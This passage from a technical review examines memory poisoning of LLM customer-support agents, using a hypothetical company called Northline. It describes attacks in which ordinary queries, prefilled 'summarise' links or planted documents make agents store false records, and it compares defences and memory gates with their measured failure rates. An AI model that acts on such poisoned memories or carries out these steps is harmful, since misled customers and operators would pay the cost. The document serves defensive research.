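Dash and colleagues also tested four published prompt injection defences against these attacks. The best, PromptArmor, uses a large language model to inspect incoming text. It flagged 68% of the attacks and 1% of harmless inputs. PIGuard, a much smaller classifier, raised fewer false alarms but caught only 38% of attacks. DataFilter and CommandSans flagged about half of all harmless inputs, which would make them unusable on customer attachments.

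PromptArmor caught 84% of the attacks that contained telltale signs such as commands, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts, precedents or procedures. If Northline scanned 10,000 attachments a week and 20 of them contained a plausible false fact, PromptArmor would catch eight or nine of the 20 at the lower rate. It would also flag about 100 harmless files, or about 1% of them.

Adapting the defences to memory poisoning helped only somewhat. PIGuard's detection rate rose to 48%, but with more false alarms, and PromptArmor's detection rate fell slightly. Dash and colleagues conclude that the weakness is structural. They somewhat understate the gain for CommandSans, whose false alarms dropped from 45% to 9% while its detection rate rose to 61%. But they explain the remaining failures convincingly by pointing out that a filter that reads only the incoming text cannot detect a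 wrong telephone number.

Pulipaka and colleagues had mixed results with instructions to the model. A plain warning not to form memories from outside content left GPT-5.5's injection rate for false preferences at 95%. A warning refined by automatic search cut the rate on Kimi K2.6 to 6%, but the rate rose to 65% after the attacker adapted to the new wording. Marking outside text as untrusted worked well on GPT-5.5 but poorly on GPT-5.4, where the rate stayed at 70%. With the plain and refined warnings, the models could still save what users directly asked them to.

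A separate scanner did better at finding the planted text in documents, with a score above 0.96 for the best model. That result may not carry over to candidate 5, because the scanner was built to detect text meant to make an assistant save something, and a false repair guide may contain only false repair advice.

### Companies that ask assistants to remember them

Businesses are already trying to plant memories in AI assistants for advertising. Microsoft (2026) examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, written to make assistants remember those companies favourably. Many were behind buttons that offered to summarise a page. Clicking the button opened the reader's assistant with a prefilled prompt to summarise the page and treat the company as a trusted source in future.

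All 31 were real businesses, including a security vendor, and none appeared to be a criminal front. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that their makers promote as a way to build a "presence in AI memory". A repair shop or a rival broadband company could have the same motive.

The report gives strong evidence that companies are trying this technique but weak evidence on whether it has changed any recommendation, since it counts attempts rather than successes. Microsoft says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several earlier reports in its own assistant, Copilot. The report shows an assistant's memory listing a website as trusted, but the website is made up, as is the story of a finance chief who signs a contract worth millions on poisoned advice. Microsoft calls the technique widespread but doesn't say how many links it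 examined, and it sells products that detect such links.

These links are a problem for a gate that relies on provenance, because the message arrives from the customer's own device in her logged-in session. A record of its source would name her, although she may never have read the message. If Northline's chat window accepted links that fill in a message, the gate would need a signal that a link had supplied the text. It would be simpler to switch that feature off.

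### The E17 number at the gate

Candidate 5 is what MPBench calls a plausible false fact, a type that HERMES stored 65% of the time. Neither MPBench nor *Hidden in Memory* tested a memory store shared by many users. In a shared store, one honest customer's attachment could send everyone with fault E17 to a fraudster.

Northline can use ordinary code to compare the phone number in the guide with the company's list of contact numbers, without having to judge the guide's wording. This check would stop a fraudster's number but miss a false repair step that contained no number, so technical staff would still have to confirm anything from a customer's document before it entered shared memory. The same rule has to cover what customers type, because an attacker could otherwise persuade someone to copy the sentence into the chat.

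The gate would quarantine candidate 5 and could instead store the note "customer attached a guide that gives an outside number for E17" on the customer's own file. That note includes the source and could prompt an employee to warn her. The rule would also delay good advice, such as a genuine bulletin from the router's manufacturer, until somebody at Northline had read it.

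## Ordinary queries that poison a memory shared by many users

Keeping customers' documents out of shared memory doesn't protect the agent's records of cases it has solved. Many agents save completed tasks and reuse them as examples when someone asks a similar question. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* that an ordinary user can poison those examples just by asking the agent questions. They call the attack MINJA.

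### How an attacker gets the agent to write the false record

The agents in this study save each task as a pair (q, R), where q is the user's query and R is the reasoning the agent produced. When a new query arrives, the agent retrieves the few saved pairs whose queries most resemble it and puts them in the context window as worked examples. The language model then tends to reason the same way. All users' pairs go into one store. The attacker can't edit the store or change anyone else's query.

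The attacker chooses a victim term, such as a product name, and a target term to replace it. The attacker wants the agent to answer later questions about the first product as if they were about the second. A model would not normally make that switch by itself, so the attacker asks a normal question about the victim term and adds a plausible justification for the switch. The agent repeats the justification as the first step of its reasoning, works through the rest of the task for the wrong product, and saves the result.

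The query in that first record includes the attacker's justification, so it looks less like anything an honest user would ask, and the agent is less likely to retrieve it. The attacker therefore asks again with a little less justification each time. The agent retrieves the earlier false records as examples and needs less prompting to make the same switch. Eventually the store holds a normal question paired with wrong reasoning. Because the agent wrote that reasoning, a gate that gives more weight to the agent's output than to a user's claims would be especially likely to admit it.

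Dong and colleagues assume that user feedback helps decide which records an agent keeps. This feedback is a simple memory gate, but during the attack it comes from the attacker. If Northline saved a solution whenever a customer clicked "this solved my problem", the attacker would click it too.

### What the two success rates measure

Dong and colleagues tested a shopping agent in a simulated store, an agent that writes code to search hospital databases, and their own question-answering agent. They tried nine pairs of victim and target terms in each of six set-ups. For each pair, they sent 15 attack queries (10 for the question-answering agent) randomly mixed with harmless ones.

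| Agent and planted error | Model | Injection rate | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital database MIMIC-III: wrong patient | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| Hospital database eICU: wrong drug | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Shopping: wrong product | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Shopping: wrong product | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions: wrong answer | GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions: wrong answer | GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |

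The injection rate is the share of attack queries for which the agent produced the planted reasoning. Attack success is the share of new questions about the victim term that the agent answered with that reasoning after the attacker had finished. Attack success measures the combined effect of 10 to 15 attack queries, so multiplying it by the injection rate would count the injection step twice. The injection rate averaged 98.2%, and attack success averaged 76.8%. Attack success exceeded 70% in only three of the six set-ups, though later work often reports it as "over 70%".

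The agents' average performance on questions without the victim term changed by less than two percentage points in the hospital and shopping tests, but fell by 10 points in the multiple-choice tests. A company that tracked only its agent's overall accuracy could easily miss the attack.

GPT-4o screened the queries well only when its instructions were written for the specific attack. With instructions for the hospital attack, it flagged 261 of 270 hostile hospital queries but none of the 225 aimed at the other two agents. With general instructions to flag anything risky, it caught 53 of the 135 hostile shopping queries and also flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries to MIMIC-III.

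### A retest with correct records already in memory

The memory in those tests started empty or nearly empty, which favours the attacker. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) repeated the attack on a health record agent whose memory already held a few correct records. The tests used two smaller models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tried 50 versions of the attack wording on a single pair of patients. The agent retrieved records by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one query into another.

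| Correct records at the start | Attack queries | Records retrieved | GPT-4o-mini: injection, success | Llama: injection, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 100%, 62% | 100%, 53% |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 27%, 7% | 100%, 0% |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 26%, 6% | 99%, 0% |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 50%, 20% | 94%, 13% |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | 100%, 38% | 98%, 27% |

Two of the six correct records concerned the patient under attack. They resembled later questions about that patient more closely than the false records did, because the false records also mentioned a second patient. The agent had room for only three examples, so it usually left the false records out. Doubling the number of attack queries made no real difference, but the agent did include false records when it retrieved more examples.

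With Llama, the agent still accepted nearly every false record but at first never acted on one. A hospital in that position might think its memory was safe, then raise the retrieval limit to improve the agent's answers and cause it to act on false records that had been there for months.

Sunil and colleagues conclude that the attack would be very hard to carry out on a real system with millions of records, but they tested only six records and at most four attack queries, which is too little evidence for that conclusion. When Dong and colleagues increased the number of harmless queries from 25 to 100, attack success fell from 69% to 31% on MIMIC-III, but only from 96% to 89% on eICU and from 99% to 98% in the shopping test. None of those harmless queries concerned the victim term. Correct records seem to help most when they answer the same question as the false one, and a large store of unrelated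 records may help very little.

Northline's protection would therefore vary by fault. Hundreds of good tickets might crowd out a false answer about a common fault, but a router released last week would have few or none, and an attacker could choose to ask about that router.

### A trust score that could not separate good from bad

Sunil and colleagues also built a memory gate that gives each candidate entry a trust score between 0 and 1. A guard, which is a language model with some fixed rules, first screens user queries and blocks the riskiest. It then rates the agent's output on code safety, relevance to the question and correctness. Further checks compare the answer with the dataset's answer key and look for wording typical of the attack. The gate stores candidates that score high enough and fail no critical check. A retrieval screen later lowers the scores of older entries and leaves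 out any that fall below a threshold.

They ran 101 attack queries against this defence with each of two models. With GPT-4o-mini, the gate received 23 candidates, scored none above 0.4, and rejected them all. The memory contained no attacks, but only because the gate had admitted nothing. With Gemini-2.0-Flash, the gate received 151 candidates and admitted 82, of which 54 were attacks. Every admitted entry scored a perfect 1.0, while the rejected ones scored between 0.28 and 0.40.

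The paper's abstract presents this as a problem of setting the threshold, but the two runs used different models, and in each run the model acted as both agent and guard. With Gemini, no candidate scored between 0.40 and 1.0, so any threshold in that range would have admitted the same 82 entries. The 28 good entries had the same score as the 54 bad ones, so no threshold could have separated them. The retrieval screen used the same scores, so it couldn't separate them either.

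If the 151 candidates were the 101 attack queries plus 50 harmless ones, which would fit the totals, the gate admitted 53% of the bad candidates and 56% of the good ones, so it barely distinguished between them. The best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is, but a threshold is only useful if the score differs between true and false entries. This score mostly reflected how confident the model was, and a well-written justification could make the model confident in a false record.

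A support agent would also have no answer key for new questions. Sunil and colleagues suggest a more practical check, using a database that the agent can't alter to verify any claim that one record has replaced another. Northline could check its product catalogue to see whether one router had really replaced another.

### Reusing solutions from earlier tickets

Suppose Northline's agent saves every resolved ticket as an example for later customers. Someone who sells signal boosters could open a series of tickets about slow connections and steer the agent towards recommending his product. Later customers with slow connections might then get the same recommendation. The shopping test is the closest match because it also replaced one product with another. It produced some of the highest success rates.

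The patient swap matters less for customer support because Northline can take the account number from the customer's login and have ordinary code use it in every database search. A false example could still confuse the agent's wording, but it could not make the agent open another customer's account. Northline would remain exposed to false examples about products, faults and policies.

The two settings also differ in who can write to memory. The health record agent serves hospital staff, whom their employer can identify and discipline. Northline's agent talks to the public, and one attacker may have several accounts or helpers. Dong and colleagues point out that a group could evade per-user query limits.

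Support answers are also harder to check. The answer to a question about a patient's last stay in intensive care is in the database, but a repair can be judged only after someone has tried it. Northline could save a solution only if its own line measurements showed the fault before the repair and no fault after it. This would exclude faults that an attacker had invented on a healthy line, but not a working repair that came with a needless recommendation to buy a booster.

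Honest customers can cause similar errors. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o agents harmless instructions that suited one user, such as counting "last year" as the past 12 months instead of the calendar year. They then gave the agents related tasks from other users. The earlier instructions changed the results in 57% to 71% of runs, depending on the dataset. The researchers chose instructions that would cause errors in those tasks, so everyday rates would probably be much lower. But the errors were hard to notice. On the eICU dataset, 98% of the failures were wrong answers and 2% were missing answers.

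Yang and colleagues also tried a gate that edits each record to remove one user's conventions before storing it, and stores nothing if it can't do so safely. The error rate fell from 57% to 6% in a simulated workplace chat, where the memory contained only conversation. It fell less with the hospital databases, from 71% to 33% on eICU and from 60% to 41% on MIMIC-III. There, the gate cleaned the written description but left the convention in the saved code, which the agent then copied.

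A saved repair procedure could carry the same kind of error. For example, a customer who has her own wireless router might get a better connection when the agent turns off the wireless signal on Northline's box. The same steps would cut off the wireless connection of a customer who has only Northline's box. Nobody lied, so a gate designed to detect attackers would not catch the error. Northline would need to save the condition "customer has her own router" with the procedure and check it before using the procedure for anyone else.

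### What separate memories prevent

Northline could avoid these problems by never using one customer's memories to serve another. Lin and colleagues state the rule formally. Let π be the person asking, q the query, M the memory and scope(m) the set of people allowed to use entry m. Then retrieval must satisfy

R(q, π, M) ⊆ {m ∈ M : π ∈ scope(m)} for every q and π.

A query may return only entries that the person asking has a right to use. Under this rule, the booster seller could poison only his own examples. The rule also protects private information. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) demonstrates an attack that extracts stored records from an agent's memory, and recommends limiting the attack by separating memory by user and by session.

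A search by meaning doesn't separate customers on its own, because two people with the same problem write similar messages. Lin and colleagues describe MemLeak, a 2026 study by Mudgal and colleagues that used synthetic users to trace leaks between users. The leaks came from pooled retrieval, in which one search covers everyone's entries and returns some that belong to other users. Three controls each blocked these leaks: giving every user a separate part of the store, filtering the search by owner, and checking the owner of each result before the model saw it. Northline could use the last control as a retrieval screen even if it kept a single store.

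The rule has to hold for every way of reading the memory. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports tests of a memory service shared by several agents, with limits on what each may read. In 164 attempts to read entries that should have been off limits, search by meaning returned the entry 44% of the time. Fetching the entry by its identifier, with a key that covered the whole organisation, returned it every time. The search also missed 4 of the 28 entries it should have found. These figures come from one system, whose limits applied to agents rather than customers. A support product could still have the same flaw if it filtered searches but not direct lookups.

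If Northline's agent summarized 50 customers' tickets, the summary would have no single owner, and an owner filter would not show whose details it contained. Lin and colleagues therefore call for a separate check on the entries that went into a summary before anyone else sees it.

### What separation costs and what it leaves open

If each customer's memory is fully separate, the agent can't use what it learns from one customer to help another. If a software update broke 500 routers, the agent might have to work out the same repair 500 times. A reasonable compromise for Northline would be to keep customer facts separate and let technical staff copy tested repairs into shared memory, without the name or history of the customer who first had the problem.

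Removing private details is harder than deleting names and addresses. *Who Remembers What?* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn across users, plants private facts in the files that agents work with and checks whether those facts appear in another user's memory. Its privacy labels come from individual survey responses, because people differ on what they consider private. One Northline customer may not mind others knowing that she works nights, while another may worry that burglars could work out when her home is empty. A repair rarely depends on such details, so staff could write the shared version from the technical steps alone.

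Keeping each customer's memory separate also depends on knowing who the customer is. Dong and colleagues argue that an attacker could get around the separation by taking over someone else's account. That is true, but the attack becomes much harder, because the attacker has to break into an account for each victim instead of poisoning one store for everybody. Several people may also legitimately share a broadband account, and a false note from one of them would affect the others.

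Finally, separation does not stop customers from poisoning their own records. Northline's third candidate memory, "Was promised a refund at any time", came from the customer whose file it would enter. An owner filter would let it through whenever she asked for a refund, because it is her entry. Even if the gate rewords it as her claim, the decision to pay should depend on Northline's record of what she is entitled to.

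## Two gates built for quality: one scores usefulness, the other checks the source

Keeping customers' memories apart limits how far a false entry can spread, but Northline's agent still needs a rule for deciding what to store. Two teams published such rules in 2026. In March, Zhang and colleagues at the business software company Workday introduced A-MAC (adaptive memory admission control), which estimates how useful a candidate memory will be. In July, *ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) proposed having a language model check whether the source text supports the candidate.

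Zhang and colleagues designed their gate to keep clutter and invented facts out of memory, and Zhang and Li designed theirs to catch the agent's own mistakes in extracting facts. Neither team was trying to stop attackers, but a company that installed either gate for quality might also expect some protection from them, so this section considers how each gate would handle a lie.

### How A-MAC scores a candidate

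A-MAC gives each candidate memory m five scores between 0 and 1 and adds them up with weights:

S(m) = w₁U(m) + w₂C(m) + w₃N(m) + w₄R(m) + w₅T(m)

No weight is negative, and together they add up to 1. A-MAC admits the candidate if S(m) reaches a threshold.

| Signal | What it estimates | How A-MAC computes it |
|---|---|---|
| Utility, U | Whether later conversations will need the memory | One call to a language model |
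| Confidence, C | Whether the conversation supports it | Word overlap with the best-matching earlier message |
| Novelty, N | Whether the store lacks anything similar | 1 minus the similarity in meaning to the closest stored entry |
| Recency, R | How recently someone mentioned it | e^(−0.01t), where t is the number of hours since the mention |
| Type, T | Whether this kind of information tends to last | Fixed rules that match wording and parts of speech |

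The confidence score uses ROUGE-L, a standard measure of word overlap. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. A candidate that copies the customer's sentence scores 1, and one that shares no words with it scores 0.

The recency score halves about every 69 hours, so a gate that runs soon after a conversation would give nearly every candidate the same recency score, about 0.99 after an hour. Type separates candidates much better. The rules give a high score to statements about who someone is and to preferences, such as "prefers email", and a low score to passing states, such as "is annoyed today".

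Zhang and colleagues learned the weights and the threshold from conversations in which each candidate was labeled by whether it belonged in memory. They tried many combinations and kept the one that did best on average across five splits of the data, which had a threshold of 0.55.

A-MAC also checks candidates that pass the threshold for contradictions, by looking for a stored entry that is more than 0.85 similar in meaning but has different content. If the candidate has the higher score, A-MAC replaces the old entry with a merged version of the two. The paper is less clear about what happens when the old entry has the higher score. According to the text, A-MAC keeps the higher-scoring version, but the published algorithm would keep both.

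### What the LoCoMo scores measure

Zhang and colleagues tested A-MAC on LoCoMo, whose tasks require remembering conversations that language models wrote and people edited. Precision is the share of admitted memories that were worth keeping. Recall is the share of memories worth keeping that the gate admitted, so a recall of 0.972 means a false rejection rate of 2.8%. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R).

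| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Time per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemoryBank, an earlier scoring formula | 0.368 | 0.583 | 0.452 | 2,843 ms |
| A-MAC's signals with equal weights | 0.362 | 0.694 | 0.476 | 2,916 ms |
| A-mem, which relies on a language model throughout | 0.371 | 1.000 | 0.541 | 3,831 ms |
| A-MAC | 0.417 | 0.972 | 0.583 | 2,644 ms |

These figures fit a test with 36 memories worth keeping. In such a test, A-MAC would have kept 35 of them and 49 unneeded ones, while A-mem would have kept all 36 and 61 unneeded ones. A-MAC is an improvement, but most of what it stored would still have been unneeded.

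Changing the threshold made a similarly modest difference. On the data used for tuning, a threshold of 0.40 admitted 100 candidate memories, of which 36 were useful. Raising it to 0.55 removed 15 useless memories and 2 useful ones. At 0.65, the gate admitted only 57 candidates and rejected 15 of the 36 useful ones. A company that raised the threshold to make A-MAC safer would soon start to discard memories its customers wanted it to keep.

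To see which signals mattered, Zhang and colleagues removed them one at a time. Without type, F1 fell from 0.583 to 0.476, no better than using equal weights. Removing any other signal left F1 between 0.555 and 0.570. Removing confidence, the only one of the five meant to catch invented facts, lowered F1 by just 0.015. On a test this small, admitting about three more useless memories would have the same effect.

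Confidence probably mattered so little because the labels measure usefulness, not truth. A precision of 0.417 means that later tasks had no use for 58% of the stored memories, but those memories were not necessarily false. A false memory could count as a success if a later task used it.

It is hard to tell how well the results apply to customer support. Zhang and colleagues say their conversations included technical support, but they report results only for personal and professional conversations, with F1 scores of 0.482 and 0.338. The F1 of a whole test always lies between the scores of its two parts, so those figures can't come from the same calculation as the overall 0.583. *We audited LoCoMo* (penfieldlabs, 2026) found that 99 of LoCoMo's 1,540 answers were wrong.

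Speed is less of a concern, because Northline could run the whole check after the customer has left the chat. The language model call that scores utility takes 2,580 of the 2,644 milliseconds, and the other four signals take the rest.

### How ConsistencyGate checks the source

Language models make many mistakes when they extract memories, even without an attacker. *HaluMem* (2025), a benchmark built from simulated conversations, found extraction accuracy below 62% in all five memory systems whose stored entries it could inspect. Agents then tend to treat whatever they have stored as correct, which *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) classifies as a separate type of error.

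Zhang and Li give the example of an agent that stores 2015 as Alice's graduation year when the source says 2012. The wrong year is as relevant, new and recent as the right one, so a gate that scores only those qualities can't separate them. They present A-MAC as such a gate, overlooking its confidence signal. Their objection still mostly holds, because that signal measures word overlap, which a single changed year barely affects.

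ConsistencyGate asks a language model how strongly a source text c supports a candidate memory m. A rating of 1 means full support, 0.5 means partial or ambiguous support, and 0 means that the source contradicts the candidate or doesn't support it at all. The prompt forbids the use of outside knowledge. The gate repeats the question K times and averages the ratings s₁ to s_K:

p(m | c) = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K

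Zhang and Li recommend five ratings and a threshold of 0.7. For example, ratings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6 average 0.72, so the gate would admit the memory.

Averaging ratings helps when the model's answers vary, but it doesn't correct a mistake the model makes every time. In these tests the same model both extracted the facts and checked them, which may be why the extra ratings helped so little. On the synthetic test described below, going from one rating to ten lowered contamination from 6.9% to 5.6% with Qwen2.5-32B and made no difference with Llama-3.3-70B. Five ratings took 260 to 365 milliseconds per fact, compared with 54 to 75 for one. Northline could reasonably start with one rating.

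A faster version asks the model for a yes or no and compares the probabilities it assigns to the two words. This takes 23 to 28 milliseconds. It did better than the averaged ratings on short, orderly texts but worse on long conversations, where, with Qwen, its contamination was 40.0%, compared with 34.1% for the averaged ratings. Zhang and Li therefore suggest the faster version for documents and tool results, and the averaged ratings for open-ended dialogue.

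For companies that can't tune the threshold, Zhang and Li suggest one that rises from 0.4 when memory is empty to 0.8 when it is full. This would work badly for customer support because a new customer's memory is nearly empty, so the gate would be most lenient with the people Northline knows least about.

### Results on conversations and synthetic passages

Zhang and Li built three tests in which half of the candidates were false. For two of them, they took facts from existing sets of conversations, including LoCoMo, and made a false version of each by changing one detail, such as a country or a date. LoCoMo-Contam has 50 pairs of true and false facts, and MSC-Contam has 41. The third test, MemContam, has 1,000 true and 1,000 false synthetic passages.

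In the two conversation tests, the agent first read the conversations and filled its memory. Next, the researchers bypassed the gate and added the correct version of every test fact to memory. They then presented the true and false statements, and the gate compared each one with what was already in memory. The tests therefore measured whether the gate could spot a contradiction when memory already held the correct fact.

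With Qwen, contamination fell from 50% to 34.1% on LoCoMo-Contam (recall 0.58) and to 36.7% on MSC-Contam (recall 0.93). Calculating the number of facts behind these percentages from the published rates makes the two kinds of error clearer.

| Model | LoCoMo-Contam: contamination | True facts admitted, of 50 | False facts admitted, of 50 | MSC-Contam: contamination | True facts admitted, of 41 | False facts admitted, of 41 |
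|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34.1% | 29 | 15 | 36.7% | 38 | 22 |
| Gemma4-31B | 18.9% | 30 | 7 | 26.9% | 38 | 14 |
| Llama4-Scout | 29.7% | 26 | 11 | 40.0% | 39 | 26 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 19.0% | 34 | 8 | 32.1% | 38 | 18 |

Gemma and Scout used the rising threshold, so the comparison between models is not quite fair. Even so, no model did well at both tasks. On MSC-Contam, Qwen admitted more than half of the false facts. On LoCoMo-Contam, it blocked 35 of 50 false facts but also rejected 21 true ones.

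Zhang and Li attribute the lower recall to facts being stated less plainly. The facts in MSC-Contam were explicit and self-contained, such as someone's occupation. Those in LoCoMo-Contam were often implied or spread over many turns, and the model did not count them. Support customers also leave things implied. Someone who writes "calls are hopeless, the baby's always asleep" is telling Northline that she prefers email, but a strict verifier might reject that inference.

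A strict gate also looks better on a test set that is half false than it would where bad memories are rare. In the earlier example, 50 of the 10,000 candidate memories each week are bad. At the rates Qwen achieved on LoCoMo-Contam, the gate would stop 35 of the bad ones and discard nearly 4,200 true ones. At its MSC-Contam rates, it would stop 23 and discard about 730. Many of those true memories would be trivial, but some would be the useful ones that the memory was built to store.

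On the synthetic test, contamination fell to 1.2% with Qwen, and the gate kept every true fact. The agent's F1 score for answering questions rose from 0.474 to 0.840. Zhang and Li treat these results as an upper bound on what a company would see. The source texts were five short, unambiguous passages, including a recipe and a spacecraft log. A model from the same family as the verifier generated the facts. Some of the false facts were very easy to catch because the researchers had made them by adding a clause that contradicted the rest of the sentence. The gate also received the candidates ready-made, so the agent had no chance to garble them first.

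The conversation tests don't measure whether the gate improved the agent's answers, since the correct facts were in memory whatever the gate did. On the original LoCoMo conversations, with no false facts planted, the gate lowered F1 only slightly with Qwen, from 0.271 to 0.267, but by nearly four points with Scout. The agents answered poorly even without a gate, so their scores had little room to fall.

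Some of the gate's mistakes are odd. It gave a 0 to the true statement that Calvin went to a car show with his dad, because memory held that fact only inside a longer sentence about something else. It gave a 1 to "Melanie is into pottery", which the test counted as false although memory listed pottery among her hobbies. The contamination figures therefore include a few harmless entries, and the gate may perform slightly better on conversations than measured.

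### Northline's refund, address and cancellation under A-MAC

Three of Northline's candidates show how the gates treat different kinds of falsehood. A customer invented the refund promise in candidate 3, an impersonator supplied the new address in candidate 4, and the model misread "March" as "May" in candidate 6.

The paper on A-MAC doesn't list the learned weights, so the scores below are illustrative. They use weights of 0.4 for type, 0.2 each for utility and novelty, and 0.1 each for confidence and recency, which roughly match each signal's contribution in the tests. The last row shows the correct version of candidate 6 for comparison.

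| Candidate | U | C | N | R | T | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. "Was promised a refund at any time" | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.84 |
| 4. "Contact address is now a new one" | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.76 |
| 6. "Cancelled in May" | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Correct version: "Cancelled in March" | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.70 |

All of them pass the threshold of 0.55, and the invented refund gets the highest score. Its confidence is perfect because the customer did type those words, and its utility is high because a promised refund is likely to matter in a later conversation. Someone who plants a false memory wants the agent to use it, so a gate that rewards likely use tends to favour it. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) tested A-MAC against attacks and found that it admitted 84% of planted memories on average.

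Word overlap is a poor test of whether a date is right. In candidate 6, two of the three words match what the customer wrote, so the confidence score drops only to 0.67 and the total by 0.03. In a longer sentence, one wrong month would lower both scores even less. Giving confidence more weight wouldn't help much, since even at a weight of 0.4 this error would lower the total by only 0.13.

The weighted sum adds to the problem because a high score on one signal can make up for a low score on another. Candidate 6 would total 0.60 and get in even if it shared no words with the conversation. Northline could avoid this by requiring source support regardless of a candidate's other scores.

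The new address would pass the threshold, and A-MAC would then apply the conflict rule. To count as a conflict, the new address must be more than 0.85 similar to the old entry. If A-MAC measures that similarity in the same way as novelty, the new address must score less than 0.15 for novelty. The old address had no such limit when the agent first stored it, and might have scored 0.92. Even if A-MAC recalculated that score months later, with recency at zero, the old address would still beat the new one by 0.82 to 0.76.

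With these weights, an update loses because it is an update. Northline's agent would keep only the old address according to the paper's text, but according to the algorithm it would keep both and have to choose between them later. Other weights could let the new address win. In every case, a customer who had moved and an impostor who typed the same sentence would get the same result, because none of the five signals depends on who is speaking.

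### The same candidates under ConsistencyGate

ConsistencyGate's ratings depend on which text Northline gives it as the source. Northline could use the customer's message, as in the method's basic design, or the entries already in memory, as in the two conversation tests. The ratings below are again illustrative and assume that memory holds the customer's old address and nothing about refunds, cancellations or email.

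| Candidate | True? | Rating against the message | Rating against existing memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "Prefers email" | Yes | 1.0, admit | 0.0, reject |
| 3. "Was promised a refund at any time" | No | 1.0, admit | 0.0, reject |
| 4. New address, from an impostor | No | 1.0, admit | 0.0, reject |
| New address, from the real customer | Yes | 1.0, admit | 0.0, reject |
| 6. "Cancelled in May" | No | 0.0, reject | 0.0, reject |

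When the gate checks candidate memories against the message, it works as Zhang and Li intended. The customer wrote "March" and the candidate has "May", so a competent model should rate it near 0. This is a clear advantage over A-MAC, whose score barely reflected the difference. But the refund and the impostor's address both get the top rating, because the message states them plainly.

Checking a new address against memory stops the impostor, since the store already holds a different one. It also stops the customer who has moved, because her new address contradicts the old entry too. The gate can't rate her update higher than his without evidence of who she is, so Northline would keep sending her mail to the old address for as long as it stayed in memory.

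Memory systems already handle genuine updates poorly, even with no gate to block them. On the shorter of *HaluMem*'s two data sets, the memory product Mem0 missed 74% of the changes it should have recorded, and it had no gate. The tests of A-MAC and ConsistencyGate provide little evidence about updates because they used LoCoMo, which, as *When Agents Remember Too Much* points out, doesn't focus on information that changes, such as contact details.

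A more basic problem with comparing candidates with memory is that the prompt rates a claim 0 whether the source contradicts it or never mentions it. A gate that relied on memory alone would therefore reject the first mention of any fact, including "Prefers email". The conversation tests couldn't show this problem because the correct facts were already in place. If Northline wanted to compare candidates with memory, it would need to separate "contradicted" from "not mentioned" and quarantine only contradictions.

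### A faithful record and a true one

An entry is faithful if it matches what the source said, whether or not what the source said is true. Candidate 6 is neither faithful nor true, and a check against the customer's message can catch it. Candidate 3 is faithful but false, and an agent that extracts information more accurately will preserve the lie more exactly.

An entry can also be true but unfaithful to the customer's message. If a customer writes that she cancelled in May, but the agent finds the correct date in her account and stores "cancelled in March", a gate that reads only her message would reject the correction.

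Some memory systems try to avoid extraction errors by keeping the original words. *A Ground-Truth-Preserving Memory System for Personalized AI Agents* (2026) describes MemMachine, which stores raw conversations and indexes them sentence by sentence. This would have prevented the mistake about the month, because the system would have kept the word "March". But the "ground truth" it preserves is a record of what people said, so it would also have kept the sentence about the refund.

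Confident wording is an even poorer guide. Zeph's *admission.rs* (2026), part of an independent open-source version of A-MAC, computes factual confidence without checking a source. It starts at 1.0 and subtracts 0.1 for each type of hedge it finds, such as "maybe" or "I think". An honest customer who wrote "I think someone said I could get my money back" would score 0.9, while a liar who wrote "I was promised a refund" would score 1.0. The code also gives tool results a higher type score than users' messages, on the grounds that they contain factual data. That makes sense for an order database, but it is risky for a file reader, which could pass along the false repair guide behind candidate 5.

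Zhang and Li acknowledge that consistency is a proxy for correctness. They warn that people may come to regard filtered memories as verified, when the gate has only compared them with a source that may itself be unreliable. For candidate 5, that source would be the repair guide. The guide does give that number for fault E17, so the gate would find full support. Because the verifier has to read the source, an attacker could also hide text in the guide to instruct the verifier to give a high rating, though Zhang and Li didn't test this attack.

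Northline can make the same method more useful by matching the source to the claim, checking the cancellation against the account record and the refund against the record of entitlements. The entitlements wouldn't support "was promised a refund at any time", but the customer's message would support the reworded note, which presents the promise as her claim. When the message is the only source, both versions pass, so the gate alone gives Northline no reason to prefer the honest wording.

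The two gates would also work in sequence, as Zhang and Li suggest by calling them complementary. A source check could remove the misread month, and A-MAC could then discard what nobody will need again. Together they would take about three seconds per candidate, in the background. Neither gate would settle the change of address, which still depends on how the person proved their identity.

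## A gate built against attackers and the assumption that the user is trusted

A-MAC and ConsistencyGate stop an attack only when the planted memory happens to look useless or badly extracted. In July 2026 George Torres, Sharad Shrestha and Satyajayant Misra of New Mexico State University published *When Agents Remember Too Much*, which describes an attack called GhostWriter and a gate called AM-Sentry, designed with attackers in mind. Both concern an office assistant that reads its owner's email and calendar. The attackers are people who write to the owner, and the paper treats the owner as fully trusted. Northline's agent gets most of its candidate memories from the people it serves, so it matters a great deal how much AM-Sentry depends on trusting the user.

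### How GhostWriter plants a memory

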